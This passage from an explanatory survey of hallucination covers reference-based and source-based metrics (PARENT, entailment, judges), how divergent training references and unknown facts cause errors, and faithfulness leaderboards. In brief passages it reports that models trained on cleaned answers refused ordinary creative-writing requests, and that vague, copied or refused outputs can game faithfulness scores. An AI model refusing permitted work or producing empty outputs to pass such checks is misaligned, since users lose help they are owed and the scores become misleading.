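**Precision.** PARENT gives each n-gram in the output a credit of

p(x) + (1 − p(x)) × w(x)

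where p(x) is 1 if the reference contains x and 0 if it does not. (If the output repeats x more often than the reference does, p(x) is the fraction of those repetitions that the reference can match.) The n-gram therefore gets full credit if it appears in the reference, as in ordinary precision, and otherwise as much credit as the table gives it. Entailed precision is the average over all n-grams in the output.

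**Recall against the reference.** Ordinary recall counts all of the reference's n-grams equally. PARENT weights each of them by w(x):

sum of w(x) over reference n-grams found in the output / sum of w(x) over all reference n-grams

An output then loses little or nothing for leaving out words that the table does not support.

Single words show the effect of both rules:

| Word | In the reference | w | Precision credit if the output uses it | Weight in reference recall |
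|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silkworm | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Washington | no | 1 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | none |
| Grateful | no | 0 | 0 + 1 × 0 = 0 | none |
| Seattle | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Washington" gets full credit here because it is in the table, though it would get none under BLEU. "Grateful" is in neither text and gets no credit. Omitting "Silkworm" doesn't lower single-word recall, but it slightly lowers recall for longer word sequences, since "Seattle band Silkworm" contains one word from the table and so has a weight of 1/3.

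**Recall against the table.** To reward outputs that cover more of the source, PARENT also takes each value in the table and finds the longest sequence of its words that occurs in the output in the same order, not necessarily side by side. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the value and averages over all rows. The two recalls combine as

recall = (recall against reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall against table)^λ

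The weight λ can be tuned to human judgments. Without such judgments, 1 − λ is set to the reference's own recall against the table, so a reference that covers little of the table gets less weight. On WikiBio, λ averages 0.6. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R).

A simplified calculation uses only single words, ignores punctuation and takes the six infobox rows as printed. The reference covers 0.54 of the table, so λ is 0.46.

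| | Grateful Dead | Nothing further | Seattle, Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 14/17 = 0.82 | 11/11 = 1.00 | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| Recall against reference | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 10/10 = 1.00 |
| Recall against table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Combined recall | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Single-word score | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The Grateful Dead output loses precision on "California", "Grateful" and "Dead". The Seattle output loses precision only on "from", which is in neither text, and covering the birthplace offsets that loss. These scores are very close to the published ones, which is partly luck, because the full method averages over runs of one to four words.

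The example also shows that PARENT-W counts "Seattle" as a match even though the infobox gives it as Dahlquist's birthplace and the reference gives it as the home of his band. This is a weakness, because a sentence saying he was born in Skokie and died in Seattle would get full single-word credit for both places, although both claims are false.

### How well PARENT agrees with people

Dhingra and colleagues tested each score by measuring its correlation with the human scores for the models, separately for four very different systems and for 13 versions of the pointer-generator network with different settings. A correlation of 1 means the score and the workers' judgments rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated.

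| Score | Four different systems | 13 similar versions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.518 | −0.585 | −0.034 |
| BLEU | 0.548 | 0.407 | 0.478 |
| Extracted facts compared with the table | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| PARENT-C | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| PARENT-W | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.838 |

Developers often use scores such as ROUGE to choose settings. Because ROUGE correlated negatively with human ratings on WikiBio, a developer who chose the version with the highest ROUGE would have tended to pick one that people liked less.

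PARENT-W's average correlation with human judgments depended on both ways of using the table. It fell from 0.838 to 0.168 when the researchers removed w(x) from the formulas, and to 0.328 when they removed recall against the table. Tuning λ raised it to 0.913, but that figure is probably too high because they tuned λ on the same human judgments they used to measure the correlation.

PARENT's lead was less clear among similar models, where it did no better than a method that uses a second model to extract facts from each output and checks them against the table. PARENT's practical advantage is that it needs no extraction model. PARENT-W did stand out in the comparison of different systems, but that comparison had only four data points. Resampling the tables 500 times showed that the result did not depend on a few examples, but not whether it would hold for other systems.

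BLEU also had a problem with incomplete references. Among the 13 similar versions, it did worst when the researchers kept only references that the tables fully supported. Those references tended to leave out a lot, so BLEU penalized outputs that correctly included more. PARENT was stable whatever the share of divergent references. On WebNLG, a dataset whose references people wrote specifically to express the given facts, PARENT's advantage over BLEU was small, with an average correlation of 0.846 for PARENT-C and 0.815 for BLEU.

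PARENT can rank systems over a thousand tables, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two individual outputs. Given two descriptions of the same table, PARENT-C agreed with the worker's choice 60.6% of the time and BLEU 55.6%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since only one worker judged each pair.

PARENT is also a measure of overall quality, not a hallucination rate. The workers whose judgments it matches also considered style and coverage, and the false Grateful Dead output still scores 0.76. Ji and colleagues describe a variant, *PARENT-T*, that uses the table without the reference, but it too matches words and so misses differences in meaning.

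PARENT gives full precision credit to anything in the reference, including "Silkworm". Dhingra and colleagues defended this on the grounds that a system was very unlikely to produce that word without seeing it in the table. That assumption was reasonable for models trained only on WikiBio, but a current model has probably been trained on Dahlquist's Wikipedia article, so it could name his band from parametric knowledge and get credit for an extrinsic hallucination.

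### Cleaner references

Researchers have tried several ways to remove divergence. One is to pay people to write references from scratch, as for WebNLG, but their sentences tend to be less varied than natural text. Another is to filter out divergent pairs automatically. This works best when there are few such pairs, and in WikiBio it could mean discarding most of the data.

Rebuffel and colleagues kept every pair and labeled the words instead. Their program estimates whether the table supports each important word, based partly on how often the word occurs with the table's entries across the dataset. The model has separate components for content, unsupported material and fluency. During training, the component for unsupported material handles words such as "Italian" in the biography of an art director whose table gives no nationality. The developers can switch this component off when they generate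 text. Such labeling is hard to do well. In *Bootstrapping Generators from Noisy Data* (2018), two annotators matched 132 WikiBio sentences to their infoboxes by hand, and the best automatic method achieved an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of only 0.36 against such matches.

Parikh, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ToTTo*, took natural sentences and had people correct them. They found pairs of Wikipedia tables and sentences by looking for shared numbers, shared cell contents or hyperlinks, which is still heuristic pairing. Annotators then went through these steps:

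1. They highlighted the table cells that supported the sentence. About 30% of the pairs had no support at all, and the annotators went no further with them.
2. They deleted every phrase that the highlighted cells did not support. This changed 85.3% of the sentences and cut the average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9.
3. They replaced unclear pronouns with names, so that the sentence made sense on its own.
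4. They corrected the grammar, with a second group of annotators checking the result.

One original sentence described a sprinter who won a German under-23 title and was then selected for the 1995 World Championships. The table listed only her international competitions, so the annotators deleted the German title and replaced "she" with "Gabriele Becker".

The finished dataset has 120,761 training examples. The source includes the highlighted cells, which show which facts to describe. This makes the task better defined than WikiBio, where nothing indicates which of 20 fields belong in the sentence. The annotators agreed well on which cells to highlight, with a kappa of 0.856. This is not directly comparable with the 0.30 for WikiBio because the questions were different, but identifying the evidence seems to be easier than judging a whole sentence.

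The references are not perfect. Human judges rated 93.6% of them as faithful, and Parikh and colleagues estimated from a sample of 100 that 12% of the sentences required background information. The two best models at the time produced faithful sentences in 76.2% and 73.6% of cases. These figures are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they bear on whether divergent references cause hallucination, which a later section discusses.

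### What changed between 2024 and 2026

PARENT remained in use as the main performance score in *SPOR* (2024), a method for testing whether models can handle new combinations of data. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024) instead describes corrections to badly structured source tables in ToTTo, meant to reduce factual errors without changing the references.

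Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned language models from three families and sorted the test examples by their word-overlap measure of divergence. All the models scored lower on highly divergent examples, by BLEU, PARENT and two other measures. Part of this fall is automatic, because an output can't be expected to match details in the reference that are missing from the source. However, scores also fell on one of the measures, BARTScore, which estimates how probable the output is given the source and does not use the reference. The tables in the high-divergence group may have been harder to describe.

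The larger change was that researchers began to work without reference texts. *FreshTab* (Onderková, Plátek and colleagues, 2025) collects new Wikipedia tables each month, so that the models can't have seen them in training, and provides no reference texts. In its main experiment, people marked the words in each output that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check against the table. One model wrote that the film *Bird* had won the most awards at a festival, although the table listed only that film's awards.

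This removes divergence from the evaluation, but an automatic score still has to replace the human readers. Two older models trained to judge whether a table entails a sentence had correlations of only 0.11 and 0.12 with the human error marks. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model given nearly the same instructions as the people, reached 0.53. The human readers found no more errors on new tables than on familiar ones, although the older scores were worse for the new tables. Errors did not increase partly because the models made simpler statements about the new tables, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

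Counting errors against the source also lets evaluators separate kinds of error that a single score would combine. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) compares three versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with much smaller models trained to imitate such large models. The large versions made 0.14 to 0.50 incorrect statements per output, compared with 1.13 for the best small model. Hallucinations were counted separately, and without fine-tuning, the large models hallucinated more often than the best small ones.

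In *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation*, Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf (2026) show that matching the reference can still conflict with staying faithful to the source, even with ToTTo's cleaner references. They tested LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights that fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With no example descriptions in the prompt, LLaDA scored 11.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the references, and an entailment model gave its outputs an average score of 0.78 for support from the table. With five examples, BLEU rose to 22.0 and the entailment score fell to 0.52.

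Fine-tuning on 5,000 ToTTo examples had a similar effect. With one example in the prompt, the fine-tuned model had the highest BLEU in the study, 24.15, but its entailment score was 0.36, compared with 0.63 for the original model. Human ratings also favored the original model. People read 30 outputs from each version, generated with three examples in the prompt, and judged 47% of the original model's outputs faithful, compared with 27% of the fine-tuned model's. These ratings are a useful check because a bare list of table cells could score well on entailment without being a good description. The most common error after fine-tuning was swapping one name or other detail for another, which barely affects a score based on shared words, such as BLEU.

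## Whether divergent references cause hallucination

Experiments that change the training references confirm that training a model on divergent references makes it add unsupported details. Divergence explains much less about errors that contradict the source, and models trained on fairly clean references still make many mistakes.

### What the training loss rewards

Write q(r | s) for the probability that a writer produces reference r for source s, and p(r | s) for the probability that the model gives it. The average training loss for s is

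−Σ q(r | s) log p(r | s) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where the sum runs over all possible references. H(q), the entropy, measures how much the references vary, and training can't change it. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the writers', and it is zero only when the two are identical. The lowest possible loss therefore belongs to a model that reproduces the references in their actual proportions, including the details that their sources don't support.

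Take the Orrock example again. Suppose a share d of the references for records like hers add a year of death, which the records never give. If the model adds one with probability a, this choice contributes a loss of

−d ln a − (1 − d) ln(1 − a)

which is smallest when a = d. With d = 0.6, the loss is 0.67 at a = 0.6 but 2.77 at a = 0.01, so training pushes the model away from leaving the year out. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) makes the same point about noisy references in general. Because the loss requires some probability for every possible reference, even rare bad ones can change a model's behavior a lot.

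The model also has to produce a particular year. A biographer can look the year up, but a model with no other information about Orrock can only learn which years are common for musicians born in 1931. If 40 years are equally likely, a year sampled from them is right 2.5% of the time. A model can therefore learn to write mostly false details even when every reference it was trained on is true.

The result a = d holds only for a perfectly fitted model with random sampling. With greedy decoding, the same model would add a year to every biography if d were above 0.5 and to none if d were below 0.5. The argument about wrong years also depends on the model having no parametric knowledge of the person. If its training data included her obituary, the model may give the correct year.

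### The XSum news summaries

XSum contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary as its reference. The summary is the journalist's introduction to the article, and it often includes true information that the rest of the article does not repeat.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, collected the reference summary and the summaries from four models for 500 of these articles. Three trained annotators compared every summary with its article and marked any words that the article did not support. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three marked the same word, so the figures are conservative.

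One article reports that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It does not mention the year of the election, but the reference does: 2016. The models made worse additions:

- A pointer-generator network, which can copy words from the article, called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" and reported that he had already become mayor. The article mentions UKIP supporters, and the party's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, which probably explains the first name.
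- A transformer (the standard design for language models) without pretraining described Goldsmith's Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, as a former mayor.
- A fine-tuned GPT model, which the researchers left out of the human evaluation because of its low automatic scores, gave the right year but wrote about a "Zac Goldwin" who wanted to be Labour's candidate.
- A transformer that started from the pretrained weights of BERT, an earlier language model, wrote: "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election." The article supports all of this.

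Across the 500 articles, the models hallucinated about as often as the journalists:

| Share of 500 summaries | Any hallucination | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 76.9% | 73.1% | 7.4% |
| Pretrained transformer | 73.1% | 64.1% | 16.9% |
| Pointer-generator network | 75.3% | 63.3% | 19.9% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 71.5% | 17.7% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 79.3% | 68.1% | 19.1% |

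The close match in the "any hallucination" column is weaker support for the derivation than it looks, because it is partly a coincidence. All four models had fewer extrinsic hallucinations than the references and more intrinsic ones, and the two differences roughly cancel out. The extrinsic column is the fairer test. The models' rates there are 2 to 10 percentage points below the references', which is still fairly close, given that the software searched for high-probability summaries instead of sampling at random.

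### How many of the additions were false

The annotators then checked the models' hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google. For 90% to 97% of the summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, depending on the model, at least one annotator did not judge the summary true. Maynez and colleagues presumed the references were factual and did not check them. If the references are factual, the models learned to add details as journalists do, but lacked the journalists' knowledge.

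That share probably overstates the error rate for individual details. The annotators judged whole summaries, so they gave no credit for a correct addition if something else in the sentence was false, as with the right year in the "Zac Goldwin" summary. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labeled each name, place, date and number separately in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a later pretrained model. Of 2,838 such entities, 30% were extrinsic hallucinations, and about half of these were true. For example, BART expanded one article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

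Many of the true additions seem to come from other articles in the training set. Cao and colleagues trained one model on XSum and another on CNN/DailyMail, also a news dataset, and used each to estimate the probability of the added entities. Many of the true ones were probable only under the XSum model. The same process can produce errors. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a model that added the name Ivan Watson to a summary about Americans who could not be evacuated safely. Watson, a CNN correspondent, appears in several training articles about Yemen but not in the article being summarised.

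### Errors the references do not explain

Intrinsic hallucinations were more than twice as common in the models' outputs (16.9% to 19.9%) as in the references (7.4%). Models that only imitated their references would contradict the source no more often than the references do. Some cases in the 7.4% are also harmless. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them.

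Maynez and colleagues attribute the models' extra intrinsic errors to poor understanding of the document. For example, the pointer-generator network had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations, probably because it can copy words from the document, but the most intrinsic ones, because copied words can still end up in a false statement. Divergent references may contribute to intrinsic errors indirectly by training a model to rely less on the document, but that does not follow from the derivation.

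With the same references, pretraining also raised the share of summaries that were faithful or true. The share was 34.7% for the pretrained transformer and 25.3% for the one without pretraining, which had the same number and size of layers.

Results on ToTTo, whose references were corrected by hand, also suggest that divergent references don't explain all hallucination. A model that matched these references would have produced about 6% unfaithful outputs, but the best model produced 24%. Models can make errors even when their training data has none, for statistical reasons that a later section explains.

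### Scores that miss the problem

Maynez and colleagues also tested how well automatic scores agreed with their annotators. The table gives the rank correlations:

| Score | With faithfulness | With truth |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment of the summary by the article | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similarity of words in context) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.162 | 0.113 |
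| ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 0.162 | 0.095 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

ROUGE and BERTScore compare a summary with the reference, which on XSum is usually unfaithful to the article. The question-answering score doesn't use the reference. One program writes questions from the summary, and another tries to answer them from the article. But the questions often miss the error. One summary with unsupported details passed because the question was only about who had said he was locked in a caravan.

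The entailment model did best, although it was trained on pairs of single sentences, not articles and summaries. For each article, the researchers used it to choose the best-supported summary from the four models. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for the pretrained transformer alone, but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9. Entailment is easy to exploit if used alone, because a summary that copied the article's first sentence word for word would always pass.

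### Cleaning the training pairs

The comparisons so far show that models' outputs resemble their references, but not that the references cause the hallucination. To show causation, researchers have to change the references and retrain the model.

Cao and colleagues split the XSum training pairs into about 50,000 clean ones and 150,000 potentially noisy ones, whose references named an entity that did not appear in the article. They trained models on 50,000 clean pairs, on 50,000 noisy pairs and on mixtures of the two. As the noisy share rose, the share of factual entities in BART's outputs fell and its ROUGE score went up. PEGASUS, another pretrained model, showed the same trend.

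This is the most direct evidence that divergent references cause extrinsic hallucination, because the amount of training data stayed the same. However, a classifier judged the entities, and it was 91% accurate on hand-labeled examples. Clean pairs may also come from articles that are easier to summarise.

Cleaning the training data did not eliminate non-factual entities either. When BART and PEGASUS were trained on the clean pairs, the classifier still rated 8% of BART's entities and 15% of PEGASUS's as non-factual. Both models had the same references, so something else must explain the difference between them, possibly their pretraining.

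If divergent references cause hallucination, a larger model should not be more faithful to its source, because it fits its references better. Mahapatra and Garain found that in three families of fine-tuned models, the larger versions usually scored slightly lower for faithfulness to source tables and other data. This finding depends on a single automatic score.

Another approach is to keep the dataset but reduce the influence of bad pairs. Loss truncation ignores the training examples with the highest loss, on the theory that a reference the model finds very improbable is often a noisy one. Cao and colleagues compared it with their own method, which penalizes the model for producing entities that their classifier considers false:

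| Training method on XSum | Factual entities | Entities absent from the article | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.8% | 42.0% | 45.1 |
| Loss truncation, dropping 30% | 83.9% | 41.3% | 44.1 |
| Loss truncation, dropping 70% | 84.1% | 40.6% | 42.7 |
| Penalty for false entities, mild | 90.1% | 37.2% | 44.6 |
| Penalty for false entities, strong | 92.5% | 32.8% | 43.0 |

Loss truncation helped very little here, even when it discarded most of the data. The penalty's advantage in the first column is partly circular, because the same classifier set the penalty and did the scoring. However, the strong penalty also raised an independent measure of faithfulness from 34.6 to 40.8.

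Filtering reduces coverage. *CaPE* (2021) reports that training on a filtered quarter of XSum lowered ROUGE scores by 8% to 18% and entity recall, which measures how many of the expected names and numbers the summary includes, by 20%. Some of this loss is desirable, because a model that stops inventing details no longer matches references that contain them. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) supports this explanation. On test articles whose references added no new entities, a model trained on filtered data matched the references' entities better than one trained on unfiltered data, with little loss in ROUGE.

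Small datasets have fewer examples to lose to filtering. *mFACE* (2022) reports that in 42 of 45 languages, an entailment model classified fewer than half of the reference news summaries as entailed by their articles. Filtering the Scottish Gaelic data would leave 557 of 1,313 examples.

A less wasteful method deletes only the divergent sentence from a reference. In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024), this reduced the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN's longer summaries. XSum references have only one sentence, so deleting it meant dropping the whole example, and the rate fell by only 3.3%.

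The largest effect comes from a more recent system that answers questions using retrieved documents. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) investigated why ClimateGPT, a climate science model with 7 billion weights, often didn't use the passages it received. The passages supported only 30% of the claims in its answers. Some of its fine-tuning data consisted of questions with passages and human-written answers, and in the largest group of these, the passages supported only 43% of the answers' claims. The annotators had listed the web pages they used, and a program had then picked the passage that seemed most relevant, which is another case of heuristic pairing.

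The researchers retrained the model without about 3,300 of the examples with passages, roughly 4% of the fine-tuning data, and support rose from 30% to 57%. Removing the 8,500 answers that came without a passage as well made almost no difference. This suggests that the harm came from training on passages paired with answers that did not follow them. When the researchers also removed about 1,200 tasks such as summarising a supplied text, whose answers were 90% supported, support dropped to 49%, so faithful examples helped. GPT-4o scored the answers without a systematic human check, but a second automatic method also found an improvement, from 6% to 34% of answers fully supported.

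### Answers with facts the model does not know

Most current chatbots learn to answer questions from examples that include no source document, so strictly speaking the reference answer has nothing to diverge from. The nearest equivalent is a training answer that contains a fact not stored in the model's parameters. The writer knew the fact, but the model can only learn to produce claims of that kind.

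In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question 170 times, using ten prompts, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

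Unknown facts did little harm at first, because the model learned them much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at peak accuracy on a separate set of questions, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. The unknown facts did more harm with longer training. With half the facts unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. With only unknown facts, accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

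A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / dataset size)

The effect was not limited to similar questions. Learning unknown locations, for example, could make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the decline. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8%, both at the early stopping point and after 50 passes. But at the early stopping point it answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the ordinary model.

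### Forgetting or learned guessing

These results resemble the effect of divergent references, but the cause may be different. In the ordinary version of the experiment, the model answered every test question, whatever the share of unknown facts. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that the model lost access to facts it could previously produce, not that it guessed more often.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the decline in newer models and looked for its cause. They taught a model invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented places had realistic names and by at most 4 when they had codes. If training on unknown facts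 simply taught the model to guess, both types of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts.

Their explanation is interference. The model represents similar names in similar ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In their main experiment, the loss of accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2 when they added a training term that kept the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier version, and the model still learned the new facts. This result is hard to explain if the new facts themselves are the main problem.

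However, Kaplan and colleagues measured only questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning, and learned guessing would matter most for questions it could never answer. A model could also learn to guess about random codes without changing how it handles ordinary names. So their experiment shows that interference causes forgetting, but it does not rule out learned guessing elsewhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions the way the unknown examples in their training data were answered, as we would expect if they had learned to guess.

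Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, provide a more direct test with longer answers. They divided the training answers for Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, into separate claims and checked which ones the model could already recall. They then made three versions of the data with different shares of known claims, keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers (1,777) and refusals (302) the same. Each version of the model wrote biographies of 500 people:

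| Known share of factual claims in training answers | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

The refusals are the most informative result. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the one whose answers were limited to known facts refused often. A likely reason is that its examples consistently differed between questions it could and could not answer. When the answers also contained unknown facts, that difference disappeared and the model wrote a biography of almost anyone, which looks like learned guessing rather than forgetting.

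However, the effect was not proportional, since moving from 50% known claims to none barely changed the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The training answers also became shorter, falling from an average of 16.5 claims to 12.6, which makes the three versions harder to compare. Limiting answers to known facts also had drawbacks. The model trained only on known claims produced far fewer correct statements, and in a related experiment, a model trained on similarly cleaned answers refused 30 of 541 ordinary instructions, mostly requests for creative writing.

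Later training can also change the result. Becker and colleagues tested public versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each training stage. In biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after fine-tuning to 45.7% after preference tuning and 51.8% after reinforcement learning, while refusals rose from 9 to 229 out of 500. On WildHalu, which covers a wider range of subjects, including many without Wikipedia pages, the share of supported claims hardly changed, from 77.9% to 78.5%.

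## Faithfulness to a supplied document

Reference texts often diverge from their sources, so most current tests of faithfulness compare the output directly with its source instead. The score then depends on the program that makes the comparison, which is usually another model.

### Entailment, questions and judges

Suppose a document about Nell Orrock, the invented clarinettist, contains the sentence "In 1955 Nell Orrock replaced her brother Tom in the Harbour Quartet." A model summarises it as "In 1955 Nell Orrock joined her brother Tom in the Harbour Quartet."

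The summary contradicts the document, in which Tom had left the quartet. But eleven of the summary's twelve words come from the document, and all the names and the date are right. A program that only checks whether the same names appear in both texts would find no error.

An entailment check goes through these steps:

1. The program treats the document as the premise and splits the summary into sentences or single claims.
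2. A classifier estimates the probability that the document entails each claim.
3. The program averages the probabilities, or fails any claim below a cut-off such as 0.5.

Classifiers often treat similar wording as a sign of entailment, so one could give the Orrock sentence a probability of 0.8 and pass it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* that specialised classifiers can only handle short texts or lack the reasoning that some claims require. If a program splits a long document so that Tom's departure is in one piece and Nell's arrival in another, the classifier never receives the two facts together.

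In a question-answering check, one model writes questions about the summary and a second answers each one from both the summary and the document. The score is the share of questions whose answers match. For the Orrock sentence, the first model might write questions about when Nell joined the group, her brother's name and the group's name. The answers are 1955, Tom and the Harbour Quartet in both texts, so the false sentence scores 3 out of 3. Only a question about who played alongside her would reveal the mistake. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, add that the second model can answer a good question wrongly, and that these checks work badly when the text doesn't state the answer directly.

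The third method is to give the document and the output to a general language model, called a judge, with instructions for comparing them. In one set of instructions that Jacovi and colleagues tested, the judge labels each sentence of the output as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of support (a greeting, for example), and gives a reason. For a supported sentence, it must also quote the supporting passage. The judge could still fail on the Orrock example by quoting the sentence about Nell replacing Tom and reasoning that she did join the quartet. A strong current model would probably catch this error when shown the two sentences side by side, but it is more likely to miss it in a long summary of a long document.

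Malin and colleagues find that language-model judges usually agree with people better than the other automatic methods do. However, these judges are costly and can themselves hallucinate.

### Why a copied sentence scores perfectly

A summary that only copies the document's first sentence passes question-answering checks and judges, just as it passes an entailment check. Questions about the summary have the same answers in both texts, and a judge can quote the copied sentence as support. The summary may still be useless. The first sentence of a financial report, for example, may not mention a loss that the reader needs to know about.

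Vague answers pass for a similar reason. In one of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The supplied report supports this response, but the response doesn't answer the question. Scoring only faithfulness would reward a developer for training a model to write like this, so a test should also measure whether the output does what the user asked.

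Copying is also an imperfect sign of faithfulness, since the false Orrock sentence takes 92% of its words from the source. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, propose flagging a summary for human review when its share of words that aren't in the source is much larger than the reference summary's. They tried this on four older, fairly small models. About 97% of the words in BART's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles also occurred in the articles, and the measure flagged only 2 of 50 as high-risk. It flagged 22 of 50 summaries from PEGASUS, which took about 75% of its words from the articles. The measure can help reviewers decide what to read first, but it doesn't check any claims.

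### The main tests

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries hallucinate. It switched to a harder test in November 2025. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test covers question answering and rewriting as well as summaries. Researchers use FaithBench, a set of summaries labeled by people, mainly to test automatic hallucination detectors.

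| Test | Documents | Judge | Unit of scoring | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, original | 1,000 short documents, mainly news from CNN and the Daily Mail | HHEM-2.1, Vectara's detector | whole summary | do not count as hallucinations |
| Vectara, new | 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on ten subjects | HHEM-2.3, a commercial version | whole summary | do not count as hallucinations, but lower a separate answer rate |
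| FACTS Grounding | 1,719 prompts, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens | two language models (originally three) | whole response | count as failures if they do not address the request |
| FaithBench | passages from Vectara's original test, with summaries by ten models | people | hallucinations within a summary | not relevant, because the summaries already exist |

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per claim or per summary. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others. The chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five claims and 18% for twenty. Two models with the same error rate per claim can therefore have very different rates per summary if one writes longer summaries.

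### Vectara's leaderboard before and after the change

By August 2025 the original test could no longer separate the best models. Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the project's page from that month, lists hallucination rates of 0.6% to 1.1% for the leaders, a difference of about five summaries in 1,000. The standard error of a rate near 1% on a test of that size is about 0.3 percentage points, so chance could explain much of the order at the top.

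The early leaderboard's treatment of refusals also changed the ranking. Vectara's *hallucination leaderboard*, an early version of the project's page, explains that the company removed documents that some models refused to summarise. GPT-4 Turbo looked about as good as GPT-4 on the remaining documents, but was about 0.3 percentage points worse when Vectara compared them on all the documents.

The new articles come from news, law, medicine and technical manuals. Vectara classed 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. The prompt limits the summary to 20% of the original's length and forbids the model to use its own knowledge or infer anything. It also includes a fixed sentence for the model to use if it can't summarise the text. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination.

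Hallucination rates were much higher on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all had rates above 10%. Models did worse on more complex articles and, generally, on longer ones.

This increase doesn't mean that models became less faithful. Vectara's new test uses different documents, a different prompt and a later version of the detector, so the old and new rates aren't comparable. The gap between 3.3% and 13.6% on the new test is far too large to be chance, since the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points, but it could still partly reflect the length of the summaries or how the detector treats different writing styles.

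Excluding refusals from the hallucination rate still gives cautious models an advantage. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 100 of them, a rate of 10%. If it instead refused 50 hard articles, including 40 of those 100, its rate would fall to 60/950, or 6.3%. Vectara publishes the answer rate so that readers can see this, and its list of the 25 best models at launch included only those that answered at least 95% of the time, a threshold the model in this example would just meet. Vectara also reports the average length of the summaries but does not measure whether they cover the important points.

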